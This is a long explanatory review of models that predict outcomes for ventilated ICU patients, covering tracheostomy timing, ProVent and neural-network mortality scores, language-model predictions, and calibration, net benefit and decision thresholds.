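| | Risk if early (r₁) | Risk if waiting (r₀) | Model's prediction (p) | Benefit of operating early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
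| Patient A | 80% | 80% | 80% | None |
| Patient B | 60% | 90% | 80% | 30 points |

Both patients get the same prediction, but only B benefits from the early operation. Patient A's lungs could be so damaged that the position of the tube makes no difference to how soon they heal. Oppert and colleagues stress that a tracheostomy does not change the underlying disease. Even a patient who is certain to need weeks of ventilation may not live longer or come off the ventilator sooner with an early tracheostomy. For this reason, *From algorithms to action* (2022), an article about cancer care, warns that models that predict outcomes can do harm when doctors use them to choose treatments.

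A prediction can still settle some cases. If a patient will very probably be off the ventilator in three days without a tracheostomy, there is little reason to operate, whatever the operation's average effect. A tracheostomy can also spare a patient more discomfort if they face three more weeks with a tube in the mouth rather than three days. In both situations, doctors need to know what would happen if they waited. Most of the models in the previous section do not estimate this, because they were trained to predict who received a tracheostomy.

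### What old records cannot settle

*Establishment and validation of a predictive model for tracheotomy* (2024) contains both a model that predicts tracheostomy and a comparison of early and late operations. The researchers selected 5,357 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the MIMIC database, who had spent more than a day on a ventilator. Of these, 4,958 came off it successfully and 399 had a tracheostomy. Neither group includes patients who died with a breathing tube still in their mouth, so the model cannot identify patients who are likely to die before either outcome.

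The model's AUROC was 0.896 on patients held back for testing, but doctors could not have had all seven of its inputs early on. The researchers took pneumonia, for example, from the diagnoses recorded at discharge. Some patients may have developed it during the long ventilation that made a tracheostomy necessary. The researchers still recommend the model as an early guide to the decision.

They then compared patients who had a tracheostomy within seven days with patients who had one later, after matching the two groups on recorded characteristics. Mortality at 90 days was 21.2% in the early group and 20% in the late group. Median time on the ventilator was 10 days in the early group and 16.6 days in the late group, and median time under sedation was 8 days and 14 days, respectively. The researchers describe the shorter times as potential advantages of operating early. In TracMan, which assigned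 the timing at random, the mean difference in time on breathing support was only 1.7 days and was not statistically significant.

Part of the gap in the MIMIC-IV data follows from how the researchers defined the groups, because everyone in the late group had spent more than seven days on the ventilator before the operation. Time on the ventilator after the operation did not differ significantly between the groups. *Early (≤10 Days) vs. Late (>10 Days) Tracheostomy* describes the same pattern in other patients, who after the operation needed about three more days to stop sedation and two more weeks to leave the ventilator, whether they had it early or late. Timing could still matter, because if a tracheostomy itself speeds recovery, the time from operation to recovery could also be the same in both groups, and an earlier operation would then save days.

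These comparisons also suffer from confounding, which arises when something affects both the timing of the operation and the outcome. Before matching, the early and late groups in MIMIC-IV differed in severity of illness, consciousness, oxygen levels and rates of pneumonia and sepsis. Matching can balance only what the records contain, and the researchers had to leave out ventilator settings and measurements of lung mechanics because too many values were missing, even though doctors consider the state of the lungs when deciding whether an operation is safe.

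A further bias arises because patients must survive long enough to have a late operation. Suppose timing makes no difference to the outcomes of two identical groups of 100 patients. In each group, 15 patients will die by day 12, 35 will come off the ventilator by then, and 10 of the remaining 50 will die later. Doctors operate on everyone in one group on day 4, and 25 die. In the other group, they wait until day 12 and operate on the 50 who still need it, of whom 10 die. A researcher who looks only at patients with a tracheostomy will find a mortality of 25% after early operations and 20% after late ones. Early operations will also seem to shorten ventilation, because the 35 quick recoveries count only in the early group.

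The same bias affects comparisons between patients with and without a tracheostomy. *Epidemiology and patterns of tracheostomy practice* covers patients in 50 countries with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Those with a tracheostomy survived longer, but half of the tracheostomies took place on day 14 or later, and patients who died in the first two weeks had little chance of getting one. The share of patients alive at 60 or 90 days was not significantly higher with a tracheostomy.

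Confounding can also make late operations look worse, since doctors often postpone them in unstable patients. In *Association between early tracheostomy and patient outcomes in critically ill patients*, mortality rose with time on the ventilator before the operation. *The impact of delayed tracheostomy on critically ill patients receiving mechanical ventilation*, a study of 1,884 patients in China, also found more deaths after late operations, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. They still advise operating within 10 days on patients likely to need long ventilation.

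### What a trial would have to randomise

Researchers could test whether a model helps with timing by randomly assigning patients, or whole units, to one of two policies. Under one, doctors would run the model on a fixed day, operate early if its prediction was above an agreed threshold, and otherwise wait. Under the other, they would decide as they do now. The researchers would follow everyone from that day, including patients who died or recovered before any operation, and compare survival, sedation, complications and the number of tracheostomies.

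If the guided policy did better, it might be only because doctors operated more or less often than before. To learn whether the model identifies the patients who benefit, researchers would have to calculate a score for every patient, hide it from the doctors, and randomise the timing among patients with high and low scores alike. The score would be useful if early tracheostomy helped high scorers more than low scorers. SETPOINT2 cannot provide this comparison across the full range of scores, because it excluded patients with a SETscore of 10 or less. A trial designed to make the comparison would also have to be very large. Showing that an effect differs between groups takes many more patients than showing that it exists, and TracMan's 909 patients were too few to rule out a modest average effect.

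No trial of either kind appears to exist. The closest, registered as *Prognostic Estimates Among ICU Clinicians*, randomises about 238 clinicians, not patients, to make a prognosis with or without a ProVent 14 score. According to Syfrah, a website that lists the trial, its main outcome is how accurately the clinicians predict death within a year, and it should finish in June 2027. They make these predictions on days 14 to 16 of ventilation, when many patients have already had a tracheostomy.

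## How well can models predict death within 90 days or a year?

On day 7 of ventilation, the better models predict death within a year with an AUROC of about 0.72 to 0.76. A score with five inputs does roughly as well as a neural network with 250. Intensive care doctors predict about as accurately as these models, and much more accurately when they feel sure. Researchers report higher figures for some newer models, including language models, but mostly for deaths in hospital or patients at an earlier stage of illness.

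### A neural network for day 7

George and colleagues designed their network for the week when families usually have to decide about a tracheostomy. They took 4,334 ICU stays with at least 7 days of ventilation from MIMIC-III, an edition of the MIMIC database covering 2001 to 2012, and randomly assigned 80% to training and 20% to testing. They left out race, insurance and postcode to avoid reinforcing existing disparities in care. The network's AUROC was 0.74 for death within three months and 0.76 for death within 12 months.

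The team also calculated the ProVent score on day 7 for comparison. The table shows the results for both at their published cut-offs, worked out from the published rates and rounded to the nearest ten.

| 867 test stays | Deaths flagged | Deaths missed | Survivors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 3 months | 210 | 150 | 120 |
| ProVent, 3 months | 150 | 210 | 110 |
| Network, 12 months | 310 | 120 | 150 |
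| ProVent, 12 months | 310 | 120 | 210 |

At three months, the network correctly predicted about 60 more deaths than ProVent did, with a similar number of false alarms. At 12 months, the two correctly predicted the same number of deaths, and the network wrongly flagged fewer survivors. But more than a third of the patients it predicted would die within three months were still alive at that point, so this prediction is a weak reason to withhold a tracheostomy.

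The team also fitted a logistic regression to the same inputs with LASSO, which shrinks the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero, and got results similar to the network's. The network's gain over ProVent therefore probably came from the extra information about each patient and not from its layers. Two of the four inputs that most influenced the three-month prediction, age and dialysis on day 7, were already in ProVent. The other two were sodium on day 1 and heart rate on day 7.

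The published accuracy may also be too high. George and colleagues chose their final network by its AUROC in the test set and then reported that same AUROC. The 4,334 stays belonged to 3,982 patients, so a random split of stays could put one person in both the training and the test set. The inputs included diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign at discharge, and some of these may describe complications that arose after day 7. The team called for validation at other hospitals before anyone used the network widely.

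### How the ProVent scores work

The first ProVent score came from a single American hospital and gave one point for each of four risk factors on day 21 of ventilation. *A multicenter mortality prediction model for patients receiving prolonged mechanical ventilation* (Carson, Kahn and colleagues, 2012) tested the same factors at five other hospitals, on 260 patients who had spent at least 21 days on a ventilator. Of these patients, 48% died within a year.

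In the logistic regression, each additional year of age multiplied the odds of death by 1.04, so ten years multiplied them by about 1.5. Needing drugs to support blood pressure multiplied the odds by about 3, and needing dialysis by about 2.5, although both confidence intervals ranged from almost no effect to a more than sixfold increase. Because risk kept rising with age, Carson and colleagues gave a second point to patients aged 65 or older. Of the 50 patients with more than two points, 86% died within a year and only one went straight home from hospital.

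A score calculated on day 21 comes too late for most decisions about a tracheostomy. *Development and Validation of a Mortality Prediction Model for Patients* (2015) introduced ProVent 14, which uses measurements from day 14 instead and adds a fifth input, whether the patient was in hospital for something other than an injury. Injured patients tend to be younger and more likely to survive. The researchers fitted the model to 491 patients and tested it on another 245, drawn from 40 American centres.

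| | First ProVent | Revised ProVent | ProVent 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of ventilation | 21 | 21 | 14 |
| Age cut-offs | 50 | 50 and 65 | 50 and 65 |
| Platelet cut-off, per microlitre | 150,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Blood-pressure drugs and dialysis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Admission other than for injury | No | No | Yes |
| AUROC of the full formula, death within a year | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

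The full formula uses exact ages and platelet counts, and the points simplify it for bedside use with little loss of accuracy. The revised score had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.79 for its formula. The APACHE III severity score, measured on admission, had an AUROC of only 0.63 in the same patients.

Two studies published in 2026 applied ProVent 14 before day 14. *Validation and Early Application of the ProVent Score* (2026) used MIMIC-IV records from 2008 to 2022 and found AUROCs for death within a year of 0.74 on day 7, 0.72 on day 10 and 0.71 on day 14. The score ranked patients no worse when measured earlier, and it could be used for far more of them, since 1,344 were still on a ventilator on day 7 and only 249 on day 14.

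The second study, *Validation of the ProVent mortality prediction model in patients receiving ≥7 days* (Jung, Caldwell and colleagues, 2026), applied the score on day 7 to 541 people with acute respiratory distress syndrome from a trial at 48 hospitals. The score's AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.65 for APACHE III. Of the 238 known deaths within a year, 216 came in the first 90 days. For patients like these, 90-day and one-year predictions therefore cover largely the same deaths. In George and colleagues' test set, 84% of the deaths within a year came in the first three months.

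### Two results from the same hospital

George and colleagues reported an AUROC of only 0.59 for ProVent on day 7, compared with 0.74 in the 2026 validation, even though MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Part of the gap arises because the 0.59 is for death within three months, whereas the 2026 validation predicted death within a year. For death within a year, George and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.63, which is still 0.11 lower.

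| | George and colleagues | 2026 validation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of records | 2001–2012 | 2008–2022 |
| Ventilated for at least 7 days | 4,334 stays | 1,344 patients |
| Version | Apparently the first ProVent | ProVent 14 |
| Weights | Not clearly stated | Refitted to these patients |
| Dead within a year | 49% | 64–67% |
| AUROC, death within a year | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Neither team ran both versions on the same patients, so any explanation for the difference is an inference. Newer records are probably not the cause, because the AUROC in the 2026 validation was 0.73 for both 2008 to 2013 and 2017 to 2022.

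Refitting could account for some of the difference. The 2026 researchers kept ProVent 14's five inputs but calculated new weights from their own patients. This shows that the inputs carry information about risk, but it does not test the published points. But with only five inputs and more than a thousand patients, refitting should not inflate the AUROC much. Jung and colleagues also kept the score's point totals and refitted only the probability for each total. That can hardly change how the score ranks patients, and they still reached an AUROC of 0.72.

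The version of ProVent may matter more. If George and colleagues used the first ProVent's points, everyone aged 50 or older got one point for age. More than three quarters of their patients were over 50, so the score would not have distinguished most of them by age, one of the strongest predictors of death. ProVent 14 separates a 55-year-old from an 80-year-old. Its injury item probably contributed less, at least in Jung and colleagues' study, where only 7% of patients had a trauma diagnosis.

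The two teams also seem to have selected different patients. The 2026 researchers required seven consecutive days of ventilation and counted each patient once. They found less than a third as many patients as George and colleagues found stays, despite covering a longer period at the same hospital. A higher death rate does not in itself raise the AUROC, but death rates of 49% and about 65% show that the groups differed. Version and selection together seem the most plausible explanation, but the published results are not enough to separate their effects.

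Whichever of these explanations is right, the 0.59 is a poor guide to how well a simple score can perform on day 7. George and colleagues' network, with 250 inputs, reached 0.76 for death within a year, and a refitted ProVent 14, with five inputs, reached 0.74. The patients were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they give little reason to prefer the larger model.

The 2026 validation and Jung and colleagues both report good calibration, but both checked it in the same patients they had used to fit the probabilities. An Austrian validation of the day-21 formula found a similar AUROC but poor calibration.

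### What doctors and nurses can foresee

A model is useful to a doctor only if it adds to what the doctor already expects. Carson and colleagues noted that nobody had established whether ProVent was more accurate than physicians' estimates of high risk. The registered trial that gives clinicians ProVent 14 has not finished.

The most detailed evidence on clinicians' predictions comes from five intensive care units in Philadelphia. In 2013 and 2014, researchers there enrolled 303 patients who had spent three to six days in intensive care and had needed a ventilator, drugs to support blood pressure, or both. They asked each patient's attending physician and bedside nurse to predict whether the patient would be alive in six months and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Within six months, 43% of the patients had died.

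The researchers reported likelihood ratios, which show how far a prediction should shift the odds:

odds after the prediction = odds before × likelihood ratio

Before any prediction, the probability of death was 43%. It rose to 82% when a physician predicted death (likelihood ratio 5.9) and fell to about 24% when a physician predicted survival (likelihood ratio 0.41). These ratios correspond to a sensitivity of about 63% and a specificity of about 89%, compared with 58% and 76% for George and colleagues' network at three months. The AUROC was 0.76 for physicians and 0.69 for nurses.

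Physicians may have had an easier task than the network, because many of their patients would soon come off the ventilator. Physicians scored only 0.69 in the more recent study of repeated predictions described earlier.

Physicians and nurses predicted death more accurately when they were confident. Physicians rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for 120 patients, about two fifths of the total. Among these, they correctly predicted about 33 of the 40 deaths and wrongly predicted death for about 2 of the 80 survivors. Physicians' AUROC was 0.90 when they were confident and 0.70 when they were not, compared with 0.77 and 0.63 for nurses. Predictions were most reliable when the physician and nurse were both confident and agreed, though this happened for only 66 patients and the margin of error is wide.

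Physicians were probably confident about the patients whose outcomes were easiest to predict, and a model might have ranked those patients well too. Physicians would most want a model for the remaining three fifths, about whom they were unsure. A single AUROC for all patients does not show how well a model would perform in this group, and none of the validations above reports results for such patients separately.

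The Philadelphia researchers also combined clinicians' forecasts and confidence with patients' clinical data in a statistical model, which predicted six-month mortality more accurately than a model using the clinical data alone. Clinicians evidently knew something that those data did not contain, such as how a patient looked or responded from one day to the next. That favours using a model alongside a doctor's estimate, as Carson and colleagues intended for ProVent.

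The researchers asked for yes-or-no predictions rather than probabilities, so they could not check calibration. A doctor who is good at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones may still give families probabilities that are much too high or too low.

### Newer models and language models

More complex algorithms have not improved predictions much. In *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data*, Murray, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital from 27 inputs available a day after admission to intensive care. Their three machine-learned models had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.86 for a logistic regression using the same inputs. The test set was a fifth of 991 patients, with perhaps 20 deaths, too few to reveal a small advantage for either approach. All the models did worse on 4,878 later patients from the same health system,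 where the most stable one, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.78 and poor calibration.

*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports similar results for a more complex model, which treats a patient's record as a network of linked events. The researchers measured its error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). After they corrected its probabilities, the model scored 0.073 to 0.085 on three test sets from one hospital. Gradient-boosted trees, a much older method, had slightly lower error on all three.

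Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can use doctors' notes and scan reports as well as numbers. Researchers can ask an existing model for a probability of death or train it on patients with known outcomes, as *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) did for short-term mortality in intensive care. It measured accuracy with the C-index, which resembles the AUROC but also accounts for when patients die. The trained model scored 0.776, modestly better than the SAPS II severity score at 0.746, and also outperformed conventional statistical models of survival times.

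Language models without such training have performed less consistently. In a 2026 test on 435 patients with bleeding in the brain, a conventional machine-learned model ranked patients by their risk of dying in hospital better than any of the language-model approaches. With a cut-off of 50% predicted risk, the language models identified most of the patients who died but also flagged many survivors, and the results varied with the wording of the prompt. *Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit* compared language models with APACHE II and found them promising when they were also given summaries of earlier hospital stays, but not yet calibrated well enough for clinical use.

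*A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026) compared a model trained on ICU data with four clinicians and two language models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one set of cases, the trained model predicted mortality better than both language models and two of the clinicians. On another set, both language models and three of the clinicians predicted it better than the trained model. Because the ranking reversed between the two sets, it is weak evidence of which is best in general. Newer language models have since replaced both of those tested.

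*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result for 90-day mortality. At each step in its system, Decision2Care, a model assigns a probability to every available option, such as opening a particular record, and a fixed rule carries out the most probable one. When the system stops reading, it gives a probability of death. It does not write out its reasoning, but a reviewer can see how each record changed the estimate. For one woman of about 61 with a brain haemorrhage, who died within 30 days, the estimated risk of death in that period was 55% from the diagnosis alone and 79% once the system had read her scan report.

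Bao and colleagues ran the system on past records of patients with eight serious conditions, using only what was available 8 hours after arrival at the emergency department. The AUROC for death within 90 days was 0.849 across 8,570 entries. They also gave three intensive care clinicians 72 cases, chosen to include many that the system had predicted wrongly. After the results were adjusted to match the full group, the system's AUROC was 0.84 and the clinicians' ranged from 0.82 to 0.89. The system had processed about half of the records that the clinicians received. Its requests took about two seconds per case, while a clinician's prediction took more than three minutes.

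The system therefore matched clinicians who were reading a chart and could not examine the patient or talk to the nurse, as the Philadelphia physicians could. Its 0.849 is not comparable with George and colleagues' 0.74, because outcomes are easier to predict among new arrivals than among patients still on a ventilator on day 7. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the system's predictions may be based partly on decisions to limit care that doctors had already written in the chart, and that nobody has validated a threshold for acting on its mortality predictions.

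Some developers have several language models review a case together, hoping they will correct each other's mistakes. *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (Yesil, 2026) describes a September 2026 medRxiv preprint that tested this on 1,607 records from each of two ICU databases. Models in specialist roles gave risk scores and could then revise them, which they did in 84% of cases from one database and 56% from the other. The average score rose by 0.08 and 0.05, respectively. Of the 761 revisions that changed the predicted outcome, 757 changed it from survival to death. The AUROC did not clearly improve. The revised answers also cited more evidence for their conclusions and less against them.

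These figures do not fully support Yesil's headline. The higher scores are overestimates only if they exceed the observed death rate, and Yesil does not give that comparison. If the first scores were too low, the revisions could have made them more accurate. The figures do show that a second round of review can move many patients into the group predicted to die without ranking them any better. That would be a serious fault in a tool that families and doctors consult about life support.

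### What a prediction of death leaves out

Every model in this section predicts whether a patient will be alive on a certain date. A patient who is home and walking on that date counts the same as one who is in a nursing facility and still on a ventilator. Among George and colleagues' test patients, 29% died in hospital and 13% went home. Most of the others went to a nursing facility or a long-term hospital. In earlier work that Carson and colleagues cite, patients on prolonged ventilation were in a hospital or care facility, or had professional care at home, for 74% of the days they were alive during the year of their illness.

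Many patients care more about these differences than about when they will die. George and colleagues cite research in which nearly 70% of older adults valued quality of life over living longer, and write that many would rather die than survive for a long time on a ventilator. Two women with the same 40% risk of death within a year could reasonably make opposite choices about a tracheostomy if only one of them would accept living in a nursing home. Neither ProVent nor George and colleagues' network estimates the chance of leaving the ventilator or of living independently, and Jung and colleagues list as a limitation that ProVent cannot predict long-term disability.

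Doctors can fill only part of this gap. In the Philadelphia study, physicians also predicted how patients would function if they survived for six months. Their AUROC was 0.72 for using the toilet unaided, 0.68 for climbing ten stairs, and 0.61 for thinking clearly and remembering most things. The nurses' predictions of clear thinking and memory were no better than chance.

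## What must be true of a probability before it can guide a decision?

Before doctors act on a predicted risk of death, the prediction must match how often such patients die in their own hospital, and someone must have decided how high the risk has to be before anyone acts. The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it doesn't show whether either requirement is met. In a large test in Vienna, ProVent ranked patients about as well as it had in the United States, but its high predictions, which are the most likely to influence a decision to stop treatment, were much too high.

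### The same AUROC, different probabilities

A calibrated model, as described earlier, gives probabilities that match the share of patients who die. In symbols, for every probability p that it gives:

P(death | predicted risk = p) = p

The AUROC can't detect poor calibration because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. In the invented example below, two models sort 400 patients into the same four groups of 100, so both have an AUROC of 0.76.

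| Group | Died within a year | Model A's prediction | Model B's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 100 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 35 of 100 | 35% | 55% |
| 3 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 80 of 100 | 80% | 95% |

A doctor could repeat model A's figures to a family. With model B, the doctor would tell families in group 3 that the risk of death was 80%, although 40 of those 100 patients survive the year. If the unit discussed comfort care whenever the predicted risk exceeded 75%, it would do so only for group 4 using model A, but for groups 3 and 4 using model B.

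*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives an even simpler example. Dividing every prediction by 10 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a patient whose risk is 40% would be told it is 4%.

Real models differ in this way too. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two models of heart disease risk in two million British patients. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the second model overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the first model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the second would select 206.

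### How to measure calibration

The most informative check is a calibration plot, with predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share of patients who died on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. Where the curve runs below the diagonal, fewer patients died than the model predicted.

Two numbers summarise the plot. Researchers fit a line to the log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

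logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

The intercept a should be 0, and a negative value means that predictions are too high on average. The slope b should be 1. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data, often causes this. A slope above 1 means that predictions are not extreme enough. In *Developing and validating an explainable digital mortality prediction tool*, which covers extremely premature babies, a neural network and a random forest both had an AUROC of 0.757. The neural network's slope was 1.08, but the random forest's was 1.26, so the random forest's predictions were too close to the average.

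The Brier score, mentioned earlier, combines calibration and discrimination:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is 1 if patient i died and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. In the invented example, model A scores 0.197 and model B scores 0.225, while giving every patient the average risk of 49% would score 0.25. A poor score does not show whether the model ranked patients badly or gave them inaccurate probabilities.

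A model can pass all these checks and still give the wrong risk for particular kinds of patient. Van Calster and colleagues describe getting the risk right for every combination of inputs as "utopic" and advise researchers not to aim for it.

### ProVent in Vienna

In *External validation of the ProVent score for prognostication of 1-year mortality*, Dibiasi, Kimberger and colleagues tested the day-21 formula on 780 patients from 11 intensive care units at Vienna's General Hospital. All had spent at least 21 days on a ventilator between 2015 and 2019, and 380 (49%) died within a year.

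The formula's AUROC was 0.76, close to the 0.79 that Carson and colleagues had found in five American hospitals, and its Brier score was 0.21. But the intercept was −0.43 (95% confidence interval −0.59 to −0.27) and the slope 0.76 (0.62 to 0.89). The intercept means the odds of death were, on average, about 0.65 times the predicted odds. With both numbers in the equation above, a prediction of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 78% and a prediction of 50% to about 39%, while a prediction of 10% is roughly right. These conversions are approximate because researchers usually estimate the intercept with the slope held at 1.

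The points score shows a similar pattern.

| ProVent score | Died within a year, American hospitals (95% confidence interval) | American patients | Died within a year, Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% (10–29) | 72 | 15% |
| 1 | 36% (24–48) | 60 | 27% |
| 2 | 56% (45–68) | 78 | 57% |
| 3 | 81% (67–94) | 36 | 66% |
| 4 | 100% (77–100), scores 4 and 5 together | 14, scores 4 and 5 together | 72% |
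| 5 | As for 4 | As for 4 | 76% |

A doctor who relied on the American results could have told the family of a patient with a score of 4 or 5 that the patient would almost certainly die within a year. In Vienna, about a quarter of such patients were alive a year later. A family that would refuse a tracheostomy with almost no chance of survival might accept one if the chance were one in four. Dibiasi and colleagues had no data on whether the survivors were independent, in a nursing facility or still on a ventilator, so the family might still have been right to expect a poor recovery.

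Only 14 patients in the study by Carson and colleagues had a score of 4 or 5. All of them died, but the lower limit of the confidence interval for mortality was 77%, just above the Viennese figures, so the study did not establish that such patients always die.

ProVent's developers wanted few false alarms. At a cut-off of 50%, its specificity was 91% in the original study but 58% in Vienna, where 168 of the 400 survivors had a predicted risk of death above 50%.

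Overall mortality was almost the same in Vienna (49%) as in Carson and colleagues' hospitals (48%), although the Viennese patients had more of the characteristics that ProVent counts as risks. Comparing death rates would therefore not have revealed the problem. Dibiasi and colleagues suggest several reasons, including a decade of changes in treatment and differences in which patients enter intensive care and how doctors limit treatment at the end of life. They had no records of do-not-resuscitate orders, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

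### Why a passed test can mean little

Carson and colleagues called their formula's calibration excellent based on a Hosmer-Lemeshow test. The test sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, usually ten, and compares the observed and expected deaths in each. A small p-value is evidence of a mismatch. Theirs was 0.89, which means only that the test did not detect one.

A small study will often fail to detect a gap between predicted and observed deaths. Each of their groups had 26 patients. In the second-highest group, the formula predicted about 20 deaths, a risk of 77%. If the true risk had been 65%, about 17 patients would have died, and chance could easily produce a difference of three. They also ran the test on the patients they had used to fit the formula, so total predicted and observed deaths were bound to agree. The same applies to the observed-to-expected ratio of 1.00 that Jung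 and colleagues report for ProVent on day 7, alongside a Hosmer-Lemeshow p-value of 0.73.

Van Calster and colleagues advise against using the test at all. It has little power to detect problems, depends on arbitrary groups, and does not show whether predictions are too high or too low, or by how much. They cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration plot. The Vienna study had 380 and 400, and Carson and colleagues had 124 and 136.

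*Risk prediction models for sepsis-associated encephalopathy*, a review of models for brain dysfunction caused by severe infection, still misreads p-values above 0.05 as a sign of good agreement. George and colleagues confused calibration with discrimination when they wrote that they had chosen their neural network for the "highest calibration", as determined by AUROC.

### Counting the cost of false alarms

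Calibration measures show how wrong the probabilities are, but not whether doctors would do better to ignore them. Net benefit addresses this by setting the correct alarms against the false ones at a chosen threshold probability p:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here TP is the number of patients above the threshold who die, FP is the number above it who survive, and n is the number of all patients. At a threshold of 50%, p/(1 − p) is 1, so a false alarm cancels out one correct alarm. ProVent's sensitivity in Vienna was 0.81 and its specificity 0.58:

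1. TP = 0.81 × 380 = 308
2. FP = (1 − 0.58) × 400 = 168
3. Net benefit = 308/780 − (168/780) × 1 = 0.18

The model's net benefit is equivalent to correctly identifying 18 deaths per 100 patients with no false alarms. Acting as if nobody will die always has a net benefit of 0, while acting as if everybody will die would give 380/780 − 400/780, or about −0.03. The model was therefore better than either policy at this threshold, despite its poor calibration.

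A decision curve repeats the calculation across a range of thresholds. ProVent's net benefit fell as the threshold rose, and became negative above 68%. Rearranging the formula shows that net benefit is positive only when TP/(TP + FP), the share of flagged patients who die, is greater than the threshold. A calibrated model meets this condition because, at a threshold of 80% for example, everyone it flags has a true risk above 80%, so more than 80% of them will die. ProVent's predictions were too high, so at thresholds above 68% the share of flagged patients who died was smaller than the threshold.

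Most of the flagged patients still died around the point where net benefit reached zero. False alarms outweighed correct ones only because each false alarm counted for more. Dibiasi and colleagues interpret the negative values to mean that the model finds relatively more false non-survivors than true ones, which could give the wrong impression. The table shows the effect for 100 flagged patients of whom 75 die, roughly the Viennese rate at scores of 4 and 5.

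| Threshold | Weight of one false alarm | Correct alarms minus weighted false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 75 − 25 = 50 |
| 75% | 3 | 75 − 75 = 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 75 − 100 = −25 |
| 90% | 9 | 75 − 225 = −150 |

Doctors considering whether to limit treatment would presumably want a threshold in the lower half of this table. For that decision, a unit in Vienna would have done better without the original formula.

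Net benefit also has a weakness, because it gives equal credit to every correct prediction of death within the year, no matter when the patient dies. Among the Viennese patients who died, half died within 34 days of day 21, but a quarter lived for more than 103 days. Net benefit would count it as a success if doctors withdrew the ventilator from someone who would otherwise have lived for ten months.

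### Choosing a threshold

A decision threshold expresses how bad one mistake is compared with another, so no dataset can supply the right one. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer was 20% or more. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a 90% threshold for stopping life support implies that ending treatment for a patient who would have survived the year is nine times as bad as continuing it for a patient who will die.

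Reasonable people will disagree about that ratio. A patient who dreads a long death on a ventilator might set it lower, and one who would take any chance of survival might reject every threshold. Vickers and colleagues recommend judging a model only over the range of thresholds that doctors and patients could reasonably hold. In their biopsy example, that range ends at 20%. Dibiasi and colleagues found no recommendations on which measures suit patients on prolonged ventilation, so they plotted all thresholds from 0 to 100%.

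The threshold also depends on what doctors do when a patient's predicted risk exceeds it. Dibiasi and colleagues suggest a low threshold for a mandatory ethics consultation and a high one for withholding resuscitation or surgery. A false alarm that leads to a conversation about goals of care distresses the family, but the team can revise its view the next day. If the team withdraws the ventilator instead, a patient who could have survived will probably die before anyone can correct the mistake.

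The risk threshold for a conversation about goals may be so low that a model is unnecessary. In Vienna, even patients with a ProVent score of 0 had a one-year mortality of 15%. If that risk is enough to justify a conversation, the team should have one with the families of almost all patients who have spent 21 days on a ventilator.

The threshold for a treatment depends on how well it works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if a patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because it then prevents more than one heart attack per 100 patients. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. The trials described earlier are too inconclusive to do this calculation for early tracheostomy.

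### Recalibration and why it does not last

Miscalibration is often easy to reduce. The simplest correction changes only the intercept, which moves every prediction up or down. A second correction also changes the slope, which spreads predictions out or pulls them together. Neither changes how patients rank by risk, so the AUROC stays the same. With enough local data, researchers can also re-estimate the weight of every input or add new inputs.

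Dibiasi and colleagues used 546 of their patients to re-estimate ProVent's weights where this was needed to fit the Viennese data. They then added three inputs: whether the patient had had surgery, whether they were being fed through the gut, and their bilirubin level, which rises when the liver is failing. In the other 234 patients, the extended model had an AUROC of 0.81, a Brier score of 0.18 and a slope of 1.10. Its net benefit was higher than the original's at thresholds above 45%.

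This correction is promising, but 234 patients from the same hospital are too few to confirm it. The extended model's intercept was −0.27, with a confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.03, so it may still overestimate risk. Feeding through the gut could reflect local habits as well as recovery, in which case the model would need further correction at other hospitals.

A correction made for one hospital may not suit another. One-year mortality was 48% in Carson and colleagues' patients and 60% in the French patients of *One-year mortality in patients requiring prolonged mechanical ventilation*. The direction of the error can also be hard to guess. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease from 18 centres where 31% of patients had the disease. Its predictions were much too high in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, although the higher prevalence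 there (44%) might suggest they would be too low.

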